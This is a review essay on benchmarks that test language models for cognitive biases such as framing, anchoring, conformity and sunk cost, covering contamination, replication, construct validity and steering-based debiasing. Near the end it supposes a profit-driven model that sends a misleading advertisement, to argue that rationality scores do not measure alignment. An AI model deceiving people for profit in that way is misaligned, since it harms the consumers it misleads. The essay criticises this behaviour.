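A sunk cost is one that can't be recovered, and the usual rule is to ignore it and consider only future consequences. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets received a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got the discount, although neither group could recover what it had paid.

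Outside such experiments, past spending is often evidence about the future. A company that has spent a lot on a project may be close to finishing it, and a manager who abandons projects may find it harder to attract partners for the next one. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon made arguments of this kind in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010). Zhou and colleagues' reference list includes a 2018 paper on "the sunk-cost effect's instrumental rationality".

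A test can rule out these defences by changing only the past cost. Suppose a company would have to spend another $2 million to finish a project that would bring in $1.5 million, and finishing wouldn't affect anyone's reputation or later projects. The company has already spent $1 million in one version of the test and $10 million in the other. Finishing would lose another $500,000 in both versions, so a model that chooses to stop in the first and continue in the second has made an error.

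### Defecting once, cooperating for ever

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so Zhou and colleagues give credit for it in the one-off game, as a form of interpersonal rationality.

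This answer key assumes that players care only about their own money. But a player might value each dollar that goes to the other player at 75 cents. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is then worth $5.25 to her and defecting is worth $5. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $3.75 and defecting is worth $1.75. She should cooperate in both cases, and her generosity is consistent with expected utility theory.

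The players in this benchmark are also copies of one model, so they will tend to make the same choice when given the same prompt. Given that information, a model's expected payoff would be about $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate, but it makes defection less obviously the correct answer here than in a game between strangers.

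The benchmark rewards defection in the one-off game and cooperation in the endlessly repeated game. This is consistent, because players who will meet again can punish defection. But a model that always cooperates gets the worst score on the one-off game and the best on the endlessly repeated one, and a model that always defects gets the opposite scores.

Most models scored below people in game theory, but almost all scored above people in the cooperation and coordination games. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the game theory scores were low because strategic games are too complex for the models. Some of the low scores could have a simpler cause, since models that were more cooperative than people would show the same pattern. Cooperativeness would explain much less in the auction and the number-guessing game, which are also part of the game theory domain.

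### Beliefs and preferences tested separately

Bini and colleagues avoid some of these problems by separating ten questions about beliefs from six about preferences. They tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024, in four families. The table shows how the percentage of each type of answer differed between models, after allowing for differences between the families.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
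|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older ones | −23 points | +27 points | +41 points | −33 points |
| Large models against smaller ones of the same generation | −33 points | +22 points (not significant) | +24 points | −16 points |

Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. A single rationality score would have hidden these opposite trends.

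The comparison by model size is less reliable than the comparison by generation. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o came out a year later, its size is not public, and it scored higher on the general ability test they report (88.7 against 86.5). Six preference questions are also too few to represent preferences in general.

Their answer key for preferences is also narrower than expected utility theory. In one version of a question, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of winning another $1,000. In the other version, it first receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000.

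Bini and colleagues count a model as rational only if it chooses the sure option in both the gain and loss versions. A model that gambles both times is classed as "other", although it is equally consistent and may be risk-seeking. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 replies. As in the disease problem, the two options are equal on average, so switching between them need not lead to a worse result.

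On another question, all four of the main large models gave the human-like answer every time. The question comes from a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. This violates expected utility theory, because red and black cannot both have a probability below one half in the second urn. Ellsberg thought the preference could be reasonable, and some decision theorists have since developed rules that allow it.

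The dispute about tastes matters less when the prompt specifies the standard. Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, so an answer that violated the theory also violated the instruction. With this instruction, rational answers to preference questions rose by only about 4 percentage points. On the three questions about prospect theory, the researchers also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers then fell by about 29 points compared with the investor instruction alone.

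## Is the model biased, or reproducing a known experiment?

Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings. This may have backfired because the summary resembled the many texts that describe these experiments and report how people answered. A model trained on such texts may give the typical human answer because it has learned it, without having the tendency that led people to give it.

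### Experiments in the training data

Contamination occurs when a test, or a description of it and its expected result, appears in a model's training data. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain that contamination is hard to avoid because people copy and discuss benchmarks online. It is also hard to detect because the usual checks match strings of text, so they miss simple paraphrases. Comparing a model's performance on problems inside and outside its training data works better. They cite evidence that GPT-4's performance on programming-contest problems missing from its training data was much worse than its reported results.

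A programming problem that leaks into training data gives the model the right answer, but text about a psychology experiment usually contains both the answer most people gave and the one the researchers considered correct. Contamination can therefore make a model look either more human or more rational. o1 may have been repeating the textbook correction when it defended the conjunction rule in response to a question that contained no conjunction. GPT-3.5 reproduced Shafir's custody effect, which people in Many Labs 2 did not show, possibly by repeating textbook accounts of the original result.

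A disputed finding can therefore affect a model's score even if people never behaved as it describes. A failed replication adds new text to the internet but doesn't remove the old descriptions of the finding. If a benchmark also takes its human baseline from the original paper, the model's answers may come from the same source, and a close match between the answers and the baseline is then weak evidence of how people behave.

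Effects that failed to replicate can help show whether a model is reproducing a known experiment. Suppose a model shows the custody effect with Shafir's original parents, but not when it chooses between two flats, one average in every way and the other with striking strengths and weaknesses. The model is then probably reproducing the published result, because it is unlikely to have learned the effect from people's ordinary choices.

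### PsyAgentBench

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, to study how much such effects depend on a model being told which experiment it is in. One task adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of three lines matches a reference line. The answer is obvious, but several people secretly working with the experimenter first give the same wrong answer, and about a third of participants go along with them. In the version for models, five scripted agents write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies.

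A model that agrees with the agents may be susceptible to group pressure. But it may also have recognised the famous experiment and given the answer expected of a participant, or repeated a pattern it memorised from descriptions of the study.

Bose varied the prompts in three ways:

- **Name:** The prompt either named the experiment, for example by telling the model that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's study, or presented the same task as routine.
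- **Content:** The task was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. Strings of symbols replaced the lines, for example, and a fictional logistics failure replaced the disease outbreak.
- **Persona:** The model had no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

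The released data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work as intended. The table shows four of the other five, for gpt-oss-120b without a persona. Conformity is the share of answers that followed the group. Framing is the share choosing the sure option in the gain version minus the share in the loss version. For anchoring, 0 means the anchor made no difference and 1 means the answers shifted by as much as the anchor did. The sunk cost figure is how much more often the model continued a project after reading about past spending. The last column gives the human figures that Bose used for comparison.

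| Effect | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Conformity in gpt-oss-120b rose from 0 to 83.3 per cent on the textbook task when the prompt named the experiment. Its replies stated the correct answer before giving the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to the two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which conformed less than 1 per cent of the time.

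That changed when the prompt gave the models an agreeable persona. When it also named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2 per cent of the time on the textbook task but only 3.8 per cent on the invented one, as expected if it remembered the specific study. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 96.7 and 85.8 per cent, which Bose considers consistent with something more general than memory of one task. But without a persona, gpt-oss-120b's conformity fell from 83 to 39 per cent on new content, so more than half of its conformity in that condition depended on the textbook version.

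The framing result is evidence against the simplest account of contamination, which is that a model will reproduce a published result if that result was in its training data. The disease problem is famous, and its published result was very probably in gpt-oss-120b's training data. Yet the model chose the sure option almost every time in both versions when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option in 99.4 per cent of replies to the gain version and 37.5 per cent of replies to the loss version.

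That 62-point gap is larger than the 50-point gap in the 1981 experiment, which Bose uses as the human figure, and about two and a half times DeKay's 24-point gap with the standard wording. Comparing the model only with the 1981 experiment would therefore greatly understate how much the model exaggerated the human effect.

If the model had simply recalled the 1981 percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem than on the invented one, but it was smaller. The model may have learned the general pattern, that people take sure gains but gamble to avoid losses, and applied it to the new story. The larger effect on the invented problem is weak evidence, however, because it comes from one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, and with the agreeable persona the effect was about the same on both (0.56 and 0.54). With the disagreeable persona, the framing effect reversed,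 to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one.

Anchoring depended on what the model knew, and naming the experiment made little difference. The anchor had no effect on questions about real quantities, but when the quantities were invented, the model's answers were very close to the anchor. This may be reasonable, since the anchor was the only number available. People fall between these extremes because they often know something about the answer but not enough to ignore the anchor. Bose notes that questions about partly known quantities would allow a fairer comparison with people.

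Sunk costs made no difference in nine of the 12 combinations of name, content and persona, and the largest difference in the other three was about 2 percentage points. But the model was told that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so it had little reason to continue in any version. The result rules out a strong effect in these scenarios, but sunk costs might still matter in a closer decision.

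In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between its own group and another. People tend to favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, but gpt-oss-120b often refused to answer. Without a persona, naming the experiment in the prompt raised the refusal rate from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent for the textbook groups and lowered it from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent for invented groups assigned by a coin flip. With either persona, the model refused less than 5 per cent of the time. The remaining answers showed some favouritism when the prompt named the experiment, but comparing the conditions is risky because their refusal rates differed. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable output because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

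### What naming an experiment does

Naming an experiment may work as an instruction. For example, telling a model that it is a participant in a conformity study could act as a request to conform. The personas have the same problem, since describing a model as "comfortable disagreeing with others" is a fairly direct instruction not to follow the group.

Mislabeling the task would help distinguish these explanations. If a prompt called the line task an anchoring study and the model still followed the group, the word "conformity" could not be the cause. Bose proposes this test but has not run it. Bini and colleagues' result is harder to explain as obedience, because their prompt told the models to avoid the human mistakes.

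A benchmark that names the bias in its prompts may measure behaviour that would not appear in ordinary use. A prompt that leaves out the name is a better test of what a model does when someone asks it for advice, although the model may still recognise a famous problem from its content.

It is unclear how far these patterns extend to other models, because four of the five usable experiments were run only on gpt-oss-120b. The fifth, the conformity task, was also run on the two Llama models. Each experiment also compared just one textbook task with one invented task, so a different invented story might have given a different result.

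### Do findings about models replicate?

Research on models also has replication problems. An early warning, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), retested five claims about how a prompt changes a model's reasoning, using six models and 750 questions hand-picked to avoid errors.

The best-known claim was that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy. The original study reported an average improvement of about 36 per cent, but Vaugrante and colleagues found an average change of zero. Telling the model that it was an expert, or that the task was important to the user's career, improved accuracy by about 1 per cent, which was not significant. Models did not give significantly worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Repeating the question helped only the two Llama 3 models.

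Some of the original claims were exaggerated. The study of emotional prompts reported a relative improvement of 115 per cent, but it had tested 11 phrases and emphasised the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the study's results over all the phrases, the improvement was only 2.6 per cent. Picking the best phrase can make a useless phrase look effective. If the measured accuracies of 11 useless phrases vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will beat the average by about 3 points.

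A failed replication is also weaker evidence that the original finding was wrong when the subjects are models rather than people, because a correct finding about models can go out of date within a year or two. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step instruction may have helped the older models in the original study, while newer models often work through the steps without being asked. None of the five claims concerned a classic human bias, so the study is a warning about the field's methods rather than evidence against any particular bias score.

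### Wording that matters too much or too little

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Zhicheng Lin, 2025) describes how small changes to a prompt can reverse a result. In one study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Other researchers found that changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A researcher who uses only one format could easily mistake an effect of that format for a bias in the model.

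Models can also react too little when rewording changes the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in each of 30 moral scenarios from published research. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. The table shows some average ratings before and after the change.

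| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" becomes "to shave him" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Blocking a wife from leaving "home" or seeing "others" becomes "earth" and "aliens" | −3.00 to −0.06 | −3.98 to −3.67 |
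| Helping a man in a wheelchair "cross" a busy intersection becomes "into" | 3.32 to 1.76 | 3.76 to 3.60 |

The correlation between human and model ratings was at least 0.97 for every model on the original scenarios, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The ratings from Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved only slightly more, by 1.25 points.

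A benchmark that used only the original scenarios would have made the models appear to judge like people. The models may have seen those scenarios in training, or they may have responded to the similar wording without taking the change into account. Schröder and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their experiment can't separate the two. People may also have missed some of the changes. They gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, which sounds dangerous. None of the four models is a reasoning model, so newer models that work through a question before answering may respond to more of the changes.

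### Ten thousand replies from one model

Because results depend on wording, collecting more replies to the same prompt does not make a finding more general. A researcher who asks 1,000 people a question learns something about the population they came from. Asking one model 1,000 times gives her a precise estimate of how that model answers that prompt at that temperature, but very little information about other prompts or models.

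Suppose a researcher writes five wordings of a framing problem and collects 1,000 replies to the gain version and 1,000 to the loss version of each. The five framing effects are 2, 18, −4, 25 and 9 percentage points, for an average of 10. If she treats the 10,000 replies as separate participants, the margin of error is about 2 points, and the effect looks certain. But if she wants to know what would happen with other wordings, she has only five observations. The 95 per cent interval for the average effect then runs from about −5 to 25 points, which includes zero. Collecting another 90,000 replies to the same prompts would hardly narrow the interval.

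A. Pagliaro found this problem in practice in a 2026 study in *Electronics*. According to Bose, Pagliaro tested eight models for 11 biases and separated the uncertainty due to random variation in replies from that due to prompt wording. Wording was the larger source for most biases. Many effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a more cautious analysis that compared different wordings. Sunk cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models, which makes their absence from PsyAgentBench more convincing.

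Collecting only one reply per prompt causes the opposite problem, because a researcher can mistake random variation for an effect of the wording, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore recommend sampling many replies, which is good advice as long as the researcher also varies the prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as different prompts, instead of the total number of replies.

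The usual formula for sample size can be badly misleading when applied to a model's replies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups of people, a researcher needs about 250 people per group if their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same formula gives three replies per group. That might be enough to detect a difference between two particular prompts, but not to show that the difference would remain if the prompts were reworded.

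Low variation can also inflate Cohen's d, as it may have done with GPT-3.5's ratings of the scarf and the coat. In the scenario about the wife, people's average rating differed by 2.94 points between the two versions, and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.31. But the standard deviations were 1.65 and 2.47 for people and 0.04 and 0.22 for the model, so Cohen's d is larger for the model (about 2.0) than for people (about 1.4). Saynova and colleagues found effect sizes as large as 21.6 in models, while none in the Many Labs project they used exceeded 2.0.

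Some experiments don't work when one model stands in for a population. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose tested a model for the same bias by asking for its preference and the percentage of others who would agree, then comparing that estimate with the actual percentage among repeated replies. The replies were nearly all the same. If 95 of 100 replies choose the same option and the model estimates that 80 per cent of others would agree, it appears to underestimate agreement by 15 points, even though 80 per cent might be a good estimate for people. Bose rightly treats the result as an artefact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

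### Effects that survive new content

Some biases appear in new scenarios and in many models, which memory of famous experiments cannot easily explain. The best evidence is the anchoring that Malberg and colleagues found in newly generated management decisions. A model could not have learned from a textbook to raise its advertising budget because of a randomly chosen 87 per cent. This finding also fits the results of PsyAgentBench, since nobody knows the correct budget and the model has no remembered fact to compare with the anchor.

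In decisions about keeping the status quo and selling losing investments, the model's biases were the opposite of the human ones. This is also evidence that the model was not recalling published findings, since repeating them would have produced the human pattern.

Knipper and colleagues also wrote new scenarios, and all 45 models they tested gave some answers that counted as biased. This evidence is weaker because the scenarios had no control versions, so it depends on answer labels that are sometimes doubtful.

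Agreement between model families is weaker evidence of bias than agreement between different kinds of content. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so models from several companies could all have learned the same description of an experiment. Wadi and Fredette's finding that newer and larger models are more susceptible to cognitive biases could have the same explanation.

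Better memory could also explain why the newer and larger models tested by Bini and colleagues were more rational about beliefs but more human-like in their preferences, since the questions came from well-known experiments. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a probability problem, but for a choice between gambles they often report what most people preferred. A model that remembered more of this material would give more correct answers to the first kind of question and more human-like answers to the second. This hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. If the trend in preferences disappeared when researchers used unfamiliar stories and amounts, memory would be a likely cause. If it remained across many such stories, larger models would probably have acquired a more general tendency to choose as people do.

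## What can a bias score support about reasoning or alignment?

Even a bias that appears in many new scenarios shows only how a model answers a certain kind of question. Researchers often want to conclude more. Knipper and colleagues write that understanding cognitive biases in language models is "essential for evaluating their reliability, trustworthiness, and rationality". Huang and colleagues warn that the shifts in judgment they measured "can distort risk assessments in medical triage". *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports "a stronger presence of biases in models that have undergone instruction tuning".

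A bias score alone is not enough to conclude that a model reasons badly. Researchers also need a sound answer key and some assurance that the model did not just lack a fact or favour certain options. To conclude that the model is unsafe for triage, they need to compare bias scores with mistakes in triage. To attribute the bias to training, they need to test the same model before and after training, with the same scoring method.

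### What an anchoring score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Pairs of reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, so these shares are approximate.

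Anchoring shows what the missing evidence would look like. Knipper and colleagues wrote 40 anchoring scenarios. If they all measure one tendency, models that resist anchors in one half of the scenarios should also resist them in the other half and in another team's anchoring test. This agreement is called convergent evidence.

Poor agreement would also limit how well the score could predict anything else. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores not due to random error. Lin explains that the correlation between a test and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, an anchoring score could correlate at most about 0.63 with a model's error rate in real decisions, even if researchers measured that error rate perfectly.

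A bias score should also provide information beyond a model's general ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends discriminant analysis, which checks that a score does not correlate with abilities that theory treats as separate. This check is hard to pass for language models because almost all their scores are positively correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that put the share at 65.6 per cent.

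A bias score can be related to general ability, since a model that reasons better should make fewer errors. But if ability predicts the score almost perfectly, there is little reason to call it a measure of bias. Knipper and colleagues' bias resistance scores for the Qwen2.5 family show why this is a concern.

| Parameters (billions) | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness | Average of all eight biases |
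|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.296 | 0.428 | 0.427 |
| 1.5 | 0.559 | 0.132 | 0.472 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.562 | 0.348 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 7 | 0.580 | 0.358 | 0.470 | 0.611 |
| 14 | 0.703 | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.663 |
| 32 | 0.723 | 0.602 | 0.401 | 0.694 |
| 72 | 0.761 | 0.558 | 0.405 | 0.694 |

The average score rises with model size and then levels off. For anchoring, part of the rise could come from knowledge, since a larger model is more likely to have learned the population of Florida and so depends less on the anchor. Bean and colleagues recommend testing this knowledge separately and adjusting the scores for it.

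On representativeness, by contrast, the three largest models score lower than the four smallest. The larger models may have absorbed more stereotypes, or they may be better at using clothing as evidence of someone's occupation, which the answer key wrongly treats as irrelevant. The score is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Models of similar size can also have different patterns of scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.828 on overattribution and 0.664 on anchoring, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.669 and 0.761. This suggests that the tests measure something besides general ability, but they used only 20 overattribution and 40 anchoring scenarios, so other scenarios might have given a different result.

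The way a model uses a rating scale can also be mistaken for a psychological trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that response bias, a tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models on personality tests, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people. Malberg and colleagues' paired tests largely avoid this problem, because a constant preference for high numbers affects both versions equally and cancels out. The self-rating questionnaires in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark lack this control.

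### Test scores and behaviour in real tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared test scores directly with behaviour. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people facing moral dilemmas.

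The models' questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as people's do. Sexism and racism scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.47, though with 17 models that is just short of conventional statistical significance. But the scores had weak or negative correlations with the models' behavior. On both sexism and racism, models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasized warmth and generosity.

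Some of the scores were also unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items.

These results may not apply to tests of cognitive bias. Training to avoid offensive opinions may affect a model's response to a statement such as "Women are too easily offended", but it probably would not affect its answer to a question about an advertising budget. Jung and colleagues also used only one practical task for each questionnaire. Still, their study shows that tests can give similar results without predicting behaviour.

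Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four older models a survey about online shopping recommendations and found that the answers generally met the usual standards of validity. But each prompt included the answers already given, starting with a random one. A model that merely kept its answers consistent with the earlier ones would also produce strong correlations between answers to related questions.

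Some bias tests are close enough to real use that they need little further evidence. For example, developers use language models to judge which of two texts is better, and CogBias tests that task. If the order of the texts often determines the verdict, as Huang and colleagues found, the verdicts are unreliable whatever the cause.

Generalising from management scenarios to medical triage is a much bigger leap. Huang and colleagues base their warning about triage on business decisions, not medical cases. Suppose two models each handle 80 per cent of triage cases correctly until researchers add an irrelevant number to the notes, such as the previous patient's risk score. The model with the higher anchoring score then falls to 65 per cent and the other to 78 per cent. If the same pattern appeared across many models of similar ability, a hospital would have good reason to look at anchoring scores.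 Otherwise, it would do better to test each model on triage cases.

### Did training create the bias?

In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues tested language models for several biases, including the certainty effect, an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes. In the control version, a model chooses between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, it chooses between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000. The bias score is the share of replies that give the $3,000 option in the treatment version minus the share in the control version.

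The original GPT-3 scored 0.00. A version with instruction tuning scored 0.24. A later version that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards replies that people rated highly) scored 0.67. Mistral 7B went from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning.

Itzhak and colleagues justify the answer key by saying that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value. That is too strict for a cautious person, but their score survives the mistake. If *u* is the value someone places on each prize, and nothing is worth zero, preferring the certain $3,000 means that

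u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

so the same person should also choose the $3,000 option in the control version. Switching between the versions violates expected utility theory, however cautious the person is. Someone who takes the $3,000 option both times scores zero, as they should.

A score of zero can also mean that the model ignored the question. The researchers presented the options in every order, so a model that always picked the first one would choose the $3,000 option equally often in both versions and score zero. The original GPT-3 may have scored zero for a similar reason. The researchers also took the untuned models' answers from the probabilities those models assigned to a fixed set of replies, but used generated text for the tuned models. Some of the apparent increase in bias could therefore be due to a better grasp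 of the task or the change of method.

Later results were more mixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that instruction tuning made the open model OLMo-7B much more likely to be swayed by unbelievable conclusions when judging invalid arguments (from 0.00 to 0.53). But its certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite of the human pattern. They then trained OLMo and Google's T5 on each other's instruction data, repeated each training run with three random seeds, and scored the resulting models for 32 biases.

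The models' bias profiles depended more on the original model, OLMo or T5, than on the instruction data. Grouping the profiles by original model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups, so even the better grouping was loose. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute it to pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, but OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture.

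Repeating the training also changed the bias scores, slightly more than it changed scores on a general-knowledge test. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged their three runs, the resulting bias profiles correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the publicly released tuned models. They regard this as evidence of stability, but correlations of that size mean that only about a quarter to a third of the variation was shared. Their training method approximated the original and used less computation, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer who trains a model once and sees a bias score rise should repeat the run before concluding that the data caused it.

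Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that some studies find less bias in newer and larger models, while others find that greater complexity can amplify bias.

### Good reasoning and acceptable aims

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue aims that its developers, its users and the people it affects could accept. A rationality test does not measure alignment. Probability theory sets rules for consistent beliefs, and expected utility theory sets rules for consistent choices, but neither specifies what an agent should care about.

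Suppose a company uses a model to advertise a food supplement, and the model correctly predicts that an honest message would earn $600 in profit and a misleading one $1,800. If the model's only goal is profit, the rational choice is to send the misleading message. The model could make that choice while estimating probabilities accurately and being unaffected by framing or sunk costs, so it would score very well on a rationality benchmark.

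A second model's only aim is to help its users, but it neglects base rates. It tells people who test positive for a rare disease that they are almost certainly ill, when most of them are healthy. This model would get a poor rationality score despite its acceptable aim. Better reasoning would make it more helpful but would make the first model more effective at misleading people.

A developer who treated a rationality score as a measure of alignment could train a model to be less aligned. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, for example, gives credit for defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but many people would rather have an assistant that cooperates.

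Bias tests can still be useful in alignment research. If a model refuses a dangerous request in one wording and accepts it in another, a safety test that uses only the first wording will miss the problem. Researchers can find such inconsistencies without assuming anything about the model's aims.

If people tend to prefer advice that favours a guaranteed outcome, training a model on their ratings could teach it the certainty effect. Its answers would then be closer to what those people approve of but further from expected utility theory. Itzhak and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that better alignment with one human objective may have unintended effects on others.

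### Removing a bias

Huang and colleagues first tried to reduce bias through prompts. The prompts raised accuracy on the social stereotype questions by 5.9 per cent but lowered it on the Judgment tests by 4.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues describe the second result as backfiring, but accuracy on the Judgment tests measures only agreement with the model's own control answers, so the new answers may not have been worse.

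The largest gain, 40.5 per cent, was on opinion questions where models favoured the first option. If *p* is the share of replies choosing that option, the score is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

This formula suits questions with two options, but many of these questions had more. Choosing at random would select the first option 36.8 per cent of the time and score only 0.74, while choosing the first option half the time would score a perfect 1. The prompts probably reduced the models' preference for the first option, but the score doesn't show how close they came to removing it.

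Huang and colleagues also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is producing a reply. They recorded that activity, a long list of numbers, after prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and after prompts that discouraged it. The average difference between the two gave a direction, *v*. During later replies, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from the model's activity, *h*:

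h′ = h − αv

A larger α makes the intervention stronger. Across the four families of bias, this reduced the share of biased answers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B by 26 to 32 per cent.

But steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6 per cent better. A direction learned for one family worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from disturbing the model rather than removing a particular bias. For each model, the researchers also tried 31 steering strengths at each of three layers, using 100 samples per family. Choosing the best of 93 settings on so few samples favours settings that did well by chance.

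Steering also lowered average performance on 25 other benchmarks, including medical questions. Llama's average fell by less than one percentage point, while Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered it against Judgment biases. Neither model improved overall on these benchmarks, so the results give no sign that a lower bias score brings better answers elsewhere. This is a weak test, though, because few of the tasks were likely to contain anchors or sunk costs.

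The prompts used to find the Judgment direction have a different problem. One stated that similar past cases are often reliable guides. The other, meant to remove bias, stated that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". This is bad advice as a general rule because it would encourage base-rate neglect, one of the biases that Huang and colleagues place in the Judgment family.

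Suppose a factory has had 200 pump alarms, of which 180 were false. A new alarm comes with a vibration that is three times as common in real faults as in false alarms. The past alarms give odds of 1 to 9 that the fault is real, and the vibration raises them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. A "debiased" model that had learned to ignore past cases might start from even odds and arrive at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If stopping the pump costs $10,000 and missing a real fault costs $25,000, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability of a real fault is above 40 per cent, so the pump should keep running, but the "debiased" model would stop it.

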